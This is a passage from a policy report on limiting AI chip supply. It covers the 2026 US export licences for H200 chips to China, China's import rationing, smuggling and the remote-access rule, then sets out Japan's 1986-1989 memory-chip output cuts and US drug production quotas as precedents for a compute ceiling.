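IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accepted the starting figure but expected the limit to rise by 150,000 chips a quarter before levelling off. A full year at that rate would have raised the limit to about 1.5 million. CNAS expected almost no increase, and its view is more convincing because the IAPS rate relies on an analysis of 2024 production, and Hopper sales fell sharply after that year.

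To judge how much these chips would matter, CNAS compared them with China's own production. It averaged two outside estimates to forecast that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half the limit. That forecast now looks low. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes tighter controls. Even if those chips averaged half the capacity of an H200, they would equal 286,000 H200s.

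### Conditions on American supply

The rule is also meant to keep Chinese orders from reducing the supply of chips to US customers. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times", or divert factory capacity anywhere in the world from similar or better chips for US users.

CNAS doubts that any exporter could honestly sign this. The H200 uses the same TSMC process and packaging as Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. SK Hynix had sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2026, and Micron could meet only 50% to 66% of what its main customers wanted. With suppliers at capacity, making another H200 for China would probably reduce the supply of some other product to some customer.

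Chips that already exist are an exception, because selling them uses no new factory capacity. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, citing Reuters, put Nvidia's stock at about 700,000 H200s in December 2025. Under the CNAS estimate, Nvidia could have sold all of them plus only about 150,000 newly made ones before reaching the limit. The foundry condition would have mattered much more without the 50% limit, since Chinese customers had ordered over two million H200s and Nvidia had asked TSMC to increase production. Nvidia said licensed sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers.

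BIS has few ways to check such a statement. IAPS observes that an American customer whose order arrives late might at least complain, but a foundry has no reason to tell BIS how it divides its capacity. The phrase about normal lead times weakens the promise further, because a wait of many months becomes normal in a long shortage. The conditions protect only customers in the United States, so exports to China could still delay orders from Japan or Germany.

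### Who received licences

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports approvals for 879,868, about 26% of the total.

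The table combines Mathur's breakdown with the company totals in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The last row is the remainder.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Nvidia and AMD, about half each |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Nvidia and AMD, about half each |
| DiDi | 99,780 | 24,780 from Nvidia, 75,000 from AMD |
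| Alibaba | 75,000 | Nvidia |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Not stated |
| BYD | 4,000 | Not stated |
| All others | About 358,000 | Not stated |

The total is very close to CNAS's estimate of 890,000, which might suggest that BIS approved licences until it reached the limit. The AMD figures don't fit that explanation, because AMD's approvals for ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi come to about 225,000 chips, while CNAS's data imply that AMD's own limit was equivalent to only about 41,000 H200s. AMD may have sold far more MI325Xs in the United States than Epoch AI estimated, or BIS may have applied the formula loosely.

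The figure of 75,000 also recurs too often to be a coincidence. BIS seems to have allowed each large customer up to 75,000 chips from each supplier, although the published rule contains no such allowance. So officials probably divided up the total at their discretion, and the formula at most determined the size of that total.

Alibaba had sought about 950,000 chips, according to Business Today, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. At about $27,000 per chip, the price ServerNews reports, Alibaba's request would have cost almost $26 billion. ByteDance, one of Nvidia's largest Chinese customers, was planning to spend about $14 billion on all Nvidia chips in 2026. Alibaba may well have asked for more than it expected to get, and customers of a compute reserve would have reason to do the same.

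Mast's committee stressed that some buyers were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received about 31% of the approvals. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), the former US official Chris McGuire calls this "astonishing" and questions whether the Commerce Department did a serious security review. The criticism applies most strongly to Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025 and accounted for 17% of the approved chips. Business Today reports that the other three were not on the list when officials approved their licences. The Pentagon had briefly added them in February and listed them again in June.

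The records are official, but an opponent of the sales chose when to publish them. When another Republican on the committee released licences for Huawei and its chipmaker SMIC in 2021, BIS objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. The 2026 records end in May, before any of the chips had shipped.

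### Approvals and deliveries

Even when an exporter has a licence to sell, the customer must place a firm order, the chips must pass their tests, and China must let them in. Outlook India reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the three months to October. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number that BIS had approved for all suppliers. An estimate of China's computing capacity based on approvals would have been too high by several hundred thousand chips.

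### China's own ration

In January, Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only if necessary. China didn't publish a formal ban. CNAS compares this to China's 2021 restrictions on fertiliser exports, which also worked through customs inspections and let officials adjust the flow without announcing a new policy.

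Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, and that each purchase required permission from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency. According to the article, the US had cleared such companies to buy up to 100,000 each. This limit is higher than the 75,000 per supplier in the committee's records but lower than the 150,000 approved for Tencent and ByteDance from both suppliers.

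Beijing was trying to give its leading developers enough chips to compete without taking customers away from Huawei. In July, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should favour Chinese processors for running them. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. ServerNews had earlier reported that officials were considering making buyers purchase a certain number of Chinese chips with each H200 order.

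When two governments limit the same trade, the lower limit determines how much gets through. Washington had approved nearly 880,000 chips and Beijing was prepared to admit perhaps 200,000, so the 50% formula had little effect on the number that reached the mainland. Raising the American limit would not have increased exports.

CNA reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November. The two governments' rules help explain why. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. But the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia. Hong Kong meets both governments' conditions because US export law treats it as part of China, while Chinese customs treats it as outside the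 mainland. Companies may use the chips there, although Hong Kong has little spare electricity or data centre space.

At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, far more than the sales Nvidia had reported. Customers had probably not paid for most of them, so Nvidia or its distributors would bear the cost. The H200 is easier to sell elsewhere than the H20 was, so Nvidia could avoid another write-down.

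### Early buying and substitutes

Chinese companies rushed to buy H20s in July 2025 and ordered two million H200s that December, both soon after Washington had relaxed a restriction that it might easily restore. They look to have been buying in anticipation of renewed limits, but they also had an immediate use for the chips, and nobody has separated the two motives. The price of H200s in China suggests that much of the demand was for immediate use. CNA reports that at the end of October 2026 sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia had planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module.

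The evidence of stockpiling is clearer for components. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China just before the 2024 controls. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks, so that shipment could supply about 875,000 chips. A stockpile like this delays the effect of a control by a year or more, and officials may mistake the delay for failure.

Buyers also looked for chips that the limit didn't cover. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion. The card is less powerful than an H200 and complies with US export rules. A limit on one model can shift spending to others.

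### Smuggling

The ban on the H20 seems to have increased smuggling of better chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025) summarises a Financial Times investigation that used sales contracts, company filings and interviews. The investigation found that at least $1 billion worth of B200s and other banned chips had reached China in the three months or so after April 2025. Sellers charged $420,000 to $490,000 for a rack of eight B200s, around 50% more than the American price. Trade slowed after the US government said it would allow H20 sales again.

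If all of the $1 billion had been spent on B200 racks, it would have bought about 18,000 chips, with the computing capacity of roughly 40,000 H100s. Nvidia's licensed sales in its best quarter under the new rule were only about twice that. This rough comparison shows how much computing capacity can bypass a limit that officials measure through licences.

Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. The Financial Times findings make that hard to believe, although they don't show that Nvidia took part. The company says it doesn't sell banned products to Chinese customers or support them. Smuggling has since become more profitable. By October 2026, sellers were asking over 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips.

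### Closing the rental loophole

A Chinese company could also avoid the limit by renting American chips in another country. The H200 formula counts chips that go to China, so it does not include computing capacity that a Chinese developer uses in Malaysia.

BIS restricted remote access to GPUs with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), with an exception for qualifying American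 companies there.

The rule applies to some chips that are already installed, which export controls usually do not affect. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already in a foreign data centre can require a new authorisation if the owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already renting chips to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies can keep using rented chips for their recommendation systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

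Enforcement will depend on whether data centres can find out who owns their customers. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H200s at each of 20 separate sites, or 14,000 in total, as long as the sites were not linked. That would be awkward for one large training run but usable for serving its own customers or running many smaller experiments.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS seemed to think it needed a new law. The law firm also sees signs of a split inside the government. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super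 Intelligence Technology* (2026), takes the unusual step of crediting the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, the day after BIS filed the rule for publication, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had removed them from its forecasts. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The US government had not withdrawn the licences. Possible reasons include China's refusal to admit large shipments and the political pressure on Nvidia that month.

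The direct loss was small, since the chips had brought in only about 2.2% of Nvidia's data centre revenue that quarter. The policy changes did more harm by disrupting Nvidia's planning. In 20 months, Nvidia wrote off H20 stock, won back permission to sell the chip, stopped making it, asked TSMC for more H200s and then gave up selling those too. Each change wasted either chips or factory capacity that customers elsewhere wanted.

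### Technology, trade and influence

Kessler defended the January decision in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), arguing that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". There is a reasonable case for this, since a fixed performance limit would eventually cover ordinary equipment, and by late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip.

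The former congressman writing in Townhall adds that strict controls encourage rivals. After Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American parts and advertised the fact. He believes chip controls are doing the same for Huawei. But Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026, when Washington was willing to license the H200 but Beijing was keeping it out. Looser American rules could not have prevented that growth unless China had also wanted the chips.

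Changes in technology also can't explain the H20 decisions. Washington blocked the chip in April 2025 and agreed to license it in July, though the chip had not changed. Bessent said publicly that the H20 was part of a trade negotiation. The 15% and 25% payments gave the government a financial interest in approving sales but did not make the chips less useful to China's military.

Critics go further and say that Nvidia's commercial interests, and Huang's friendship with Trump, drove the changes. The public evidence includes Huang's meeting with Trump shortly before the July reversal and Nvidia's months of lobbying for the H200 decision. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia also led a campaign, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the 2025 defence package. The bill would have given American companies priority in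 buying advanced chips, a stronger version of the supply conditions that BIS adopted a few weeks later. This evidence shows that Nvidia had exceptional access and used it, but not that Trump would have decided differently without it, since he also wanted a trade deal and the revenue.

The more serious accusations remain unproven. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. No public evidence shows that the relationship influenced the H20 or H200 decisions.

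The Times also reported that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and on November 23 it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions. The investigation does not prove that they did, but such suspicions are hard to dispel when officials decide each licence privately and can change the policy at any time.

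### Congress tries to take back control

Mast's AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China much as it reviews large arms sales. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reported that in January David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post claiming the bill was meant to limit the president's authority. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the measure, and that the Democrats' election victory and the Nvidia scandal had added momentum.

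It is now one of three measures that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the final version. Senator Tim Scott, the last leader who needed to agree, did so on December 3. Of the other two, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called such mechanisms untested and possibly unworkable, but on November 30 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

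Accounts of the AI Overwatch Act's current text differ. Eastland says it would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Both say it would also restrict remote access. The White House helped draft parts of the bills but had not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The Korea Times.

The defence bill had not passed as of December 4, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. If the ban covers only chips at Blackwell level or above, BIS could keep licensing H200s under the 50% limit, which Nvidia is no longer using.

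## Japan's guided cuts in memory chip output, 1986 to 1989

In 1987 the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to produce fewer memory chips in order to raise prices. Output fell within months. A year later there was a severe worldwide shortage, and economists have disagreed about how much of it the cuts caused. American limits on AI chips have not capped production, and the Japanese cuts are perhaps the closest precedent for a chip production ceiling that officials move up and down, although they were not meant to slow a technology.

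### The price collapse

A dynamic random-access memory chip, or DRAM, holds the data a computer is working on. The 256K DRAM stored about 256,000 bits, four times as many as the older 64K chip and a quarter as many as the newer 1-megabit chip. Irwin (1996) explains in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that one company's DRAMs were almost perfectly interchangeable with another's. Factories and research were expensive, but each extra chip cost little to make, so companies were tempted to undercut each other whenever demand was weak.

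Demand weakened in late 1984, and Micron, a small American manufacturer, started a price war. In 1985 and 1986, American memory makers lost $2 billion and their Japanese competitors reportedly lost $4 billion, according to Tech Monitor. Intel and several other American companies stopped making DRAMs. Japan's share of the world market rose from under 30% in 1978 to 75%.

American companies accused Japanese companies of dumping, which here meant selling below the cost of production. Micron filed a complaint about 64K DRAMs in June 1985. Three other companies then filed one about EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. In December, the US Commerce Department opened its own case on DRAMs of 256K and above. Its preliminary finding would have imposed duties averaging about 40%.

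Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, doubts that prices below cost showed that chipmakers meant to ruin competitors. Chipmakers waste fewer chips as they gain experience, and the industry's rule of thumb was that unit costs fell 28% each time a company's total output doubled. A company that expects its costs to fall that quickly has good reason to sell its early chips at a loss.

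### The 1986 agreement

To avoid the duties, Japan signed the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement in September 1986. The Commerce Department would set a minimum US price for each Japanese company every quarter, and the Japanese government would monitor prices in other countries to prevent dumping there. A secret letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of Japan's semiconductor market within five years, up from about 8.5%. Both governments also promised not to encourage "inordinate increases" in production capacity, according to *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (1986), the text they filed under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT).

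The rule for adjusting the minimum prices used old data. Each quarter's minimum came from a cost projection for the previous quarter, which was based on actual costs in the quarter before that. Because costs were falling, the minimum tended to be too high. The Los Angeles Times' *MITI Plans to Drive Up Chip Prices* reported in September 1986 that the US price of a 256K DRAM had risen from $1.80–2.50 to $2.50–8. Japanese companies that could no longer sell in America sold more at home, where the price fell from 350 to 300 yen (about $1.94).

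This price difference encouraged diversion. Traders bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. Irwin notes that a car boot could hold about 25,000 chips. At a difference of $2 a chip, one carload could earn up to $50,000.

### How MITI reduced output

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) could not legally order companies to raise prices or make fewer chips. Instead, it set up a committee of chipmakers, their customers and outside experts to forecast supply and demand each quarter. MITI then used "administrative guidance", or informal official pressure, to persuade manufacturers to keep their total output close to the forecast, without giving individual companies quotas.

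GATT's *Japan* (1988), a panel report on a European complaint about the agreement, describes how MITI made this pressure effective. Companies had to report their costs and export prices, and anyone who withheld or falsified the price data could go to prison for up to six months. In January 1987 MITI also began requiring export licences for shipments worth more than 50,000 yen, down from 1 million. Applications almost doubled, and some took months to process. Japan insisted that its requests were voluntary and that it had never refused a licence because of price. The panel concluded that Japan's measures differed from a formal system of export control in "form rather than substance".

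MITI made its first request in February 1987, halfway through the quarter it applied to, asking companies to produce 23% less than in the last quarter of 1986. In March it asked for a 32% cut from the same baseline. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Orders Microchip Cuts in Effort to Block U.S. Sanctions* (1987) gives the new target for 256K DRAMs as 111.8 million chips for April to June. In June MITI allowed a 10% increase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Eases Production Curb on Computer Chips*.

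The table works out the other quarters from these figures, assuming that the first cut applied equally to 256K DRAMs.

| Quarter | 256K DRAMs made or requested |
|---|---|
| October–December 1986 | 164 million |
| January–March 1987 | 127 million |
| April–June 1987 | 112 million |
| July–September 1987 | 123 million |
| October–December 1987 | 164 million |
| January–March 1988 | 164 million |
| April–June 1988 | 160 million |

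Companies did not fully comply. By June 1987, the two requests had reduced Japan's memory chip output by about 20%.

### Why the United States still imposed tariffs

On March 27, a few days after MITI announced the second cut, President Reagan said he would impose 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $135 million of this to continued dumping outside the United States. The CIA had arranged chip purchases from a Japanese company's sales agents in Hong Kong to show that the agents were selling below the minimum price. The administration attributed the other $165 million to the foreign share of Japan's chip market, which had barely changed.

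MITI intended lower output to help with both complaints. One of its officials had told the Los Angeles Times in September 1986 that higher prices in Japan would make it easier for American companies to sell their chips there. But the second cut had not yet taken effect, and Japanese companies still had large stocks of unsold chips. The American chip industry's trade association also criticised the cuts, warning of "artificial shortages", although it had campaigned for higher prices. Irwin finds the criticism baffling, because lower output was the natural way for Japan to raise prices.

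The tariffs made MITI's guidance more effective by convincing companies that ignoring it would be costly. In June, Reagan lifted $51 million of the tariffs, which he called a proportional response to better compliance with the minimum prices. The Reagan Library (1987) records that DRAMs accounted for 60% of the dumping sanctions and that their compliance had risen from 59% to 85%. The amount fits a simple formula:

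$135 million × 60% × (85 − 59) / (100 − 59) ≈ $51 million

Reagan removed the remaining dumping tariffs in November. By then, customers were more worried about finding chips than about Japanese dumping.

### The 1988 shortage

Demand had started to recover while MITI was making its cuts. At the end of March 1987, Hitachi was already taking orders for chips it would not make until the last quarter of the year. Some customers ordered more than they needed from several suppliers at once, and this anticipatory buying tightened the market further. An analyst at the research firm Dataquest estimated that output of 256K chips would be about 10% short of demand even after MITI relaxed its guidance.

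In Europe, the price of a 256K DRAM rose from $1.75 in December 1986 to $2.75 in October 1987. In the first months of 1988, American spot prices (prices for immediate delivery) roughly quadrupled. The spot price of a 1-megabit chip reached nearly $40 before falling to about $24 by December, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Large customers usually had long-term contracts and paid less. Irwin's figures for the 256K chip show a smaller increase, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988.

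Computer makers raised their prices or delayed new products. The Los Angeles Times' *Digital Equipment Corp., reacting to rising microchip* (1988) reported that Digital had raised prices by about 3.5% on most of its computers and 35% on its memory upgrades. Smaller manufacturers suffered more because they had less cash and bargaining power. Flamm estimated that the agreement added over $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*.

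Some companies raised prices by more than their costs had risen. The Los Angeles Times' *Apple Scored for Big Price Hikes* reported that Apple had added up to $1,100 to the price of computers with one megabyte of memory, though a megabyte cost as little as $349 in shops.

Market analysts estimated that Japanese chipmakers made $1.2 billion in profit on 1-megabit DRAMs alone in 1988. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) argues that the minimum prices guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, about 90% of them Japanese, and harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. Micron and Texas Instruments, which had stayed in the DRAM business, also benefited. The American companies that had left did not return, and a plan for a jointly owned manufacturer, U.S. Memories, collapsed in January 1990.

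### Producers outside the cuts

High prices also helped South Korean companies. Irwin says they accelerated the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, which MITI's guidance did not cover. Flamm's data show how world production of 256K DRAMs shifted:

| Year | Japanese companies | American companies | South Korean companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 82% | 15% | 2% |
| 1987 | 66% | 24% | 9% |
| 1988 | 64% | 28% | 7% |
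| 1989 | 62% | 25% | 10% |

Japan lost the most market share in 1987, the year of the cuts, and did not regain it when MITI relaxed them. The guidance was one reason. Another was that leading manufacturers normally move to newer chips and leave the older ones to others, which helps explain why South Korea's share of 64K production rose from 10% in 1986 to 45% in 1989. But the high prices let the new producers earn money while they were still learning to make the chips.

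### How much the guidance contributed

Irwin thinks prices rose mainly because demand from computer makers surged. He thinks MITI's cuts also raised prices, though by less, and that they did so partly by affecting earlier investment decisions.

Flamm sets out three possible causes of the shortage, which could have worked together. Manufacturers may have misjudged demand and how quickly they could master the 1-megabit chip. MITI's guidance may have held back output and investment. Or the companies may have exploited their dominance of the market to keep prices high. He does not say how much each cause contributed, but he puts more weight than Irwin on how the agreement helped Japanese companies act together. *Flawed Policy*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of his later book, says his main argument is that American policy unintentionally encouraged a Japanese chip cartel.

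The production figures support Irwin. MITI's forecasts imply that at the end of 1987 Japan was making as many 256K chips as it had before the cuts, plus about 21 million 1-megabit chips. A 1-megabit chip holds four times as much data as a 256K chip, so if companies had made few 1-megabit chips in 1986, total memory output was about 50% higher than a year earlier. Flamm himself says that the production limits were becoming irrelevant by then because factories were close to full capacity. Memory shortages can also happen without government cuts. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Apple had raised the price of an unchanged MacBook Pro from $1,699 to $1,999 because of a memory shortage.

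MITI's guidance can't explain most of the shortfall in new plants when the shortage was at its worst, around June 1988. Flamm says a new plant took 12 to 18 months to start operating and could need another six months of adjustments before mass production. To have a plant ready in time, a company would have had to start it between June and December 1986. MITI had not yet asked for any cuts then, and companies were losing billions of dollars, which was reason enough not to build.

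It could have prolonged the shortage, though. MITI reportedly continued to guide investment into 1988. In *Japanese rein in chip output* (Papers Past), an official at a leading Japanese chipmaker said that falling prices would mean more trouble with the United States, "so we must have prudent production plans".

The guidance may also have slowed the switch to the new generation of chips. Tech Monitor reported that Toshiba had kept its 1-megabit DRAM production 50% below its own plan for 1987 and said MITI's quotas determined its output. MITI denied setting limits. If Toshiba's total output was half what it had planned, the 28% rule implies that its unit costs would have been about 39% higher (1 ÷ 0.72 = 1.39), because it would have been getting fewer working chips from each wafer just as demand took off. But the 1-megabit chip was hard to make in any case, because a speck of dust could ruin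 one.

The strongest evidence for Flamm's view is that large customers in Japan paid much less than foreign ones throughout 1988 and into 1989, when a surge in world demand should have raised prices everywhere. Japanese producers said they had guidelines for how many chips to export to each region, and MITI had made it harder for independent traders to buy chips in Japan and sell them abroad. These controls kept foreign customers short of chips even if they had little effect on total output.

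EPROMs were subject to the same minimum prices, and MITI asked for a 21% cut in their output, but their price did not soar in 1988. Irwin argues that this was because American companies had never stopped making EPROMs, so Japan had much less influence over the supply. The guidance seems to have done the most damage where customers had few other suppliers.

Recovering demand and low investment during the slump probably caused most of the shortage, while MITI's guidance made it worse and shifted more of the burden onto foreign customers. MITI reviewed output every quarter and began to reverse its cuts after about four months, much faster than most proposals for AI chips would allow. Companies could restart idle production lines by the end of the year, but they could not quickly build the plants they had never started. The cuts were designed for a slump but were still having an effect in the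 boom, a problem shared by any rule that relies on old measurements.

### Coordination after the guidance ended

After the GATT ruling, Japan announced in March 1989 that it would abolish the forecasting committee and stop checking export prices before shipment, according to SUNS (1989). When demand weakened that year, companies reduced output anyway. NEC, for example, decided to cut production of 1-megabit chips from 6 million to 5 million a month after the price fell from around $24 to $9.70, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

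One person told Flamm about attending unofficial meetings of managers from the major Japanese chipmakers, where each company had the same printouts of its competitors' output and capacity. This is Flamm's only account of the meetings, but it fits the companies' similar production cuts. Japan had told the GATT panel that official monitoring reassured companies that their competitors weren't cheating. A regulator enforcing a ceiling on AI chip production would need the same kind of data, and would have to keep it from the manufacturers to avoid helping them fix prices.

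The minimum prices lasted until 1991. American computer makers had been too disorganised to oppose the original agreement, but the shortage led them to form their own lobbying group in 1989, and the renewed agreement dropped the price rules.

### Differences from AI chips

MITI wanted higher prices, so it could relax its guidance once they had recovered. A government that limited AI chip production for safety reasons would expect a shortage and might have to keep the limit anyway. Customer complaints would create the same political pressure to raise the limit, but they would not show that it was too low.

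The DRAM industry also had more producers than the AI chip industry does. By a standard measure of concentration, production of 256K chips in 1987 was as spread out as if ten equal-sized companies had shared it. MITI had to persuade many companies to cooperate, while others outside Japan could sell more. TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, so a ceiling on AI chips would be easier to enforce, but customers would have few alternatives if the ceiling were too low.

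AI developers can't switch from Nvidia to Huawei as easily as computer makers in the 1980s could replace an NEC memory chip with a Samsung one, because AI software is written for particular chips and would need to be adapted. New suppliers not bound by a ceiling would therefore probably take longer to win customers than the South Korean companies did. Mistakes would also take longer to correct, since a new advanced fab needs three to five years to reach full output, compared with 18 months to two years for a DRAM plant in the 1980s.

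## US production quotas for controlled drugs

The United States has limited production of its most tightly controlled drugs since the early 1970s. Unlike MITI's informal, short-lived guidance to Japanese chipmakers, the drug quotas are legally binding, apply to each company separately and change every year. That makes them a closer model for the chip quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The drug quotas have failed to prevent either oversupply or shortages. Officials let oxycodone production grow during an epidemic of misuse, and many patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have struggled to get their medicine since 2022, although manufacturers had permission to make more.

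The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, sets quotas for drugs in the two strictest legal categories. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use, and most of their quotas are only large enough to supply researchers (150 grams of heroin in 2026). Schedule II drugs are medicines that people often misuse, including opioid painkillers such as oxycodone and stimulants such as amphetamine.

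### Setting the national quota

Section 826 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code requires a yearly total for each drug that covers the country's medical, scientific and industrial needs, its lawful exports and its reserve stocks. DEA calls this total the aggregate production quota and sets it in grams of active ingredient. If DEA counted pills, companies could get more of the drug onto the market by making each pill stronger. Counting chips has this problem too, because companies could make each chip more powerful.

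The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) forecasts patients' use of each drug in the coming year. DEA compares the forecast with prescription data and with manufacturers' sales, inventories and applications for the next year's quotas. It then publishes proposed quotas, takes public comments and issues a final order.

Most of the factors DEA considers correspond to one of the four signals for adjusting a chip ceiling:

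| What DEA considers | Where the figures come from | Closest signal for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected medical use | FDA forecasts and prescription data | Demand |
| Past sales | Reports from manufacturers and distributors | Demand |
| Research and industrial needs | Companies' quota applications | Demand |
| Inventories and reserve stocks | Companies' year-end reports | Stockpiles |
| Diversion and overdose deaths | Health agencies and prescription records | Risk |
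| Exports | Companies' quota applications | Demand and, loosely, geopolitics |

Geopolitics has the weakest counterpart in the drug quota system. A 1961 treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, obliges the United States to prevent excessive production and accumulation, according to MMJ International Holdings' *The 800-Pound Gorilla in the Room* (2026), a press release from a cannabis company. But DEA does not have to raise the oxycodone quota when a rival country makes more of the drug. A government limiting AI chips would face constant pressure to raise its limit in response to rivals' production.

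DEA has no formula for combining these factors. Anson's *DEA Plans Minor Cuts in Opioid Supply in 2027* reports that FDA expected medical use of Schedule II opioids to fall by an average of 9.68% in 2027, yet DEA proposed cutting oxycodone by only 0.81% and hydrocodone by 0.50%. The previous year, DEA proposed a small cut in morphine, then raised the quota by 10.5% about five weeks later. A manufacturer could not have predicted these decisions from the FDA forecast, though DEA may have had good reasons for them.

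The public can see and dispute proposed quotas, which was not true of the H200 licences. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) responds to the main points in 5,044 comments, many from patients. DEA set eight quotas higher than it had proposed, including those for morphine and two stimulants. But it allowed only 15 days for comment and turned down 60 requests for a public hearing.

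The decisions also come late. Under its own rules, DEA should set the national quotas by September 1 and companies' individual quotas by December 1. It published the 2026 national quotas on January 5, 2026, four months late. It partly blamed a government shutdown for the short comment period, but the shutdown began in October, after the September deadline. DEA proposed the 2027 quotas on November 10, 2026, and is taking comments until December 10, so it has missed the September deadline again. Anson, who writes for a news site for people with chronic pain, says companies can need up to six months to adjust their production and distribution.

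### Dividing the quota among companies

Making a pill usually requires two kinds of individual quota. The company that makes the active ingredient needs a manufacturing quota, and the company that turns the ingredient into pills needs a procurement quota to buy it. The seller must check that the buyer has enough procurement quota before filling an order.

To set a company's manufacturing quota, DEA estimates how much the company will sell and how much inventory it needs. DEA must by statute consider the company's current sales, the national sales trend, the length of the production cycle, the supply of raw materials, and emergencies such as strikes and fires. A company that has not made the drug before can also apply for a quota, based on what it reasonably expects to need.

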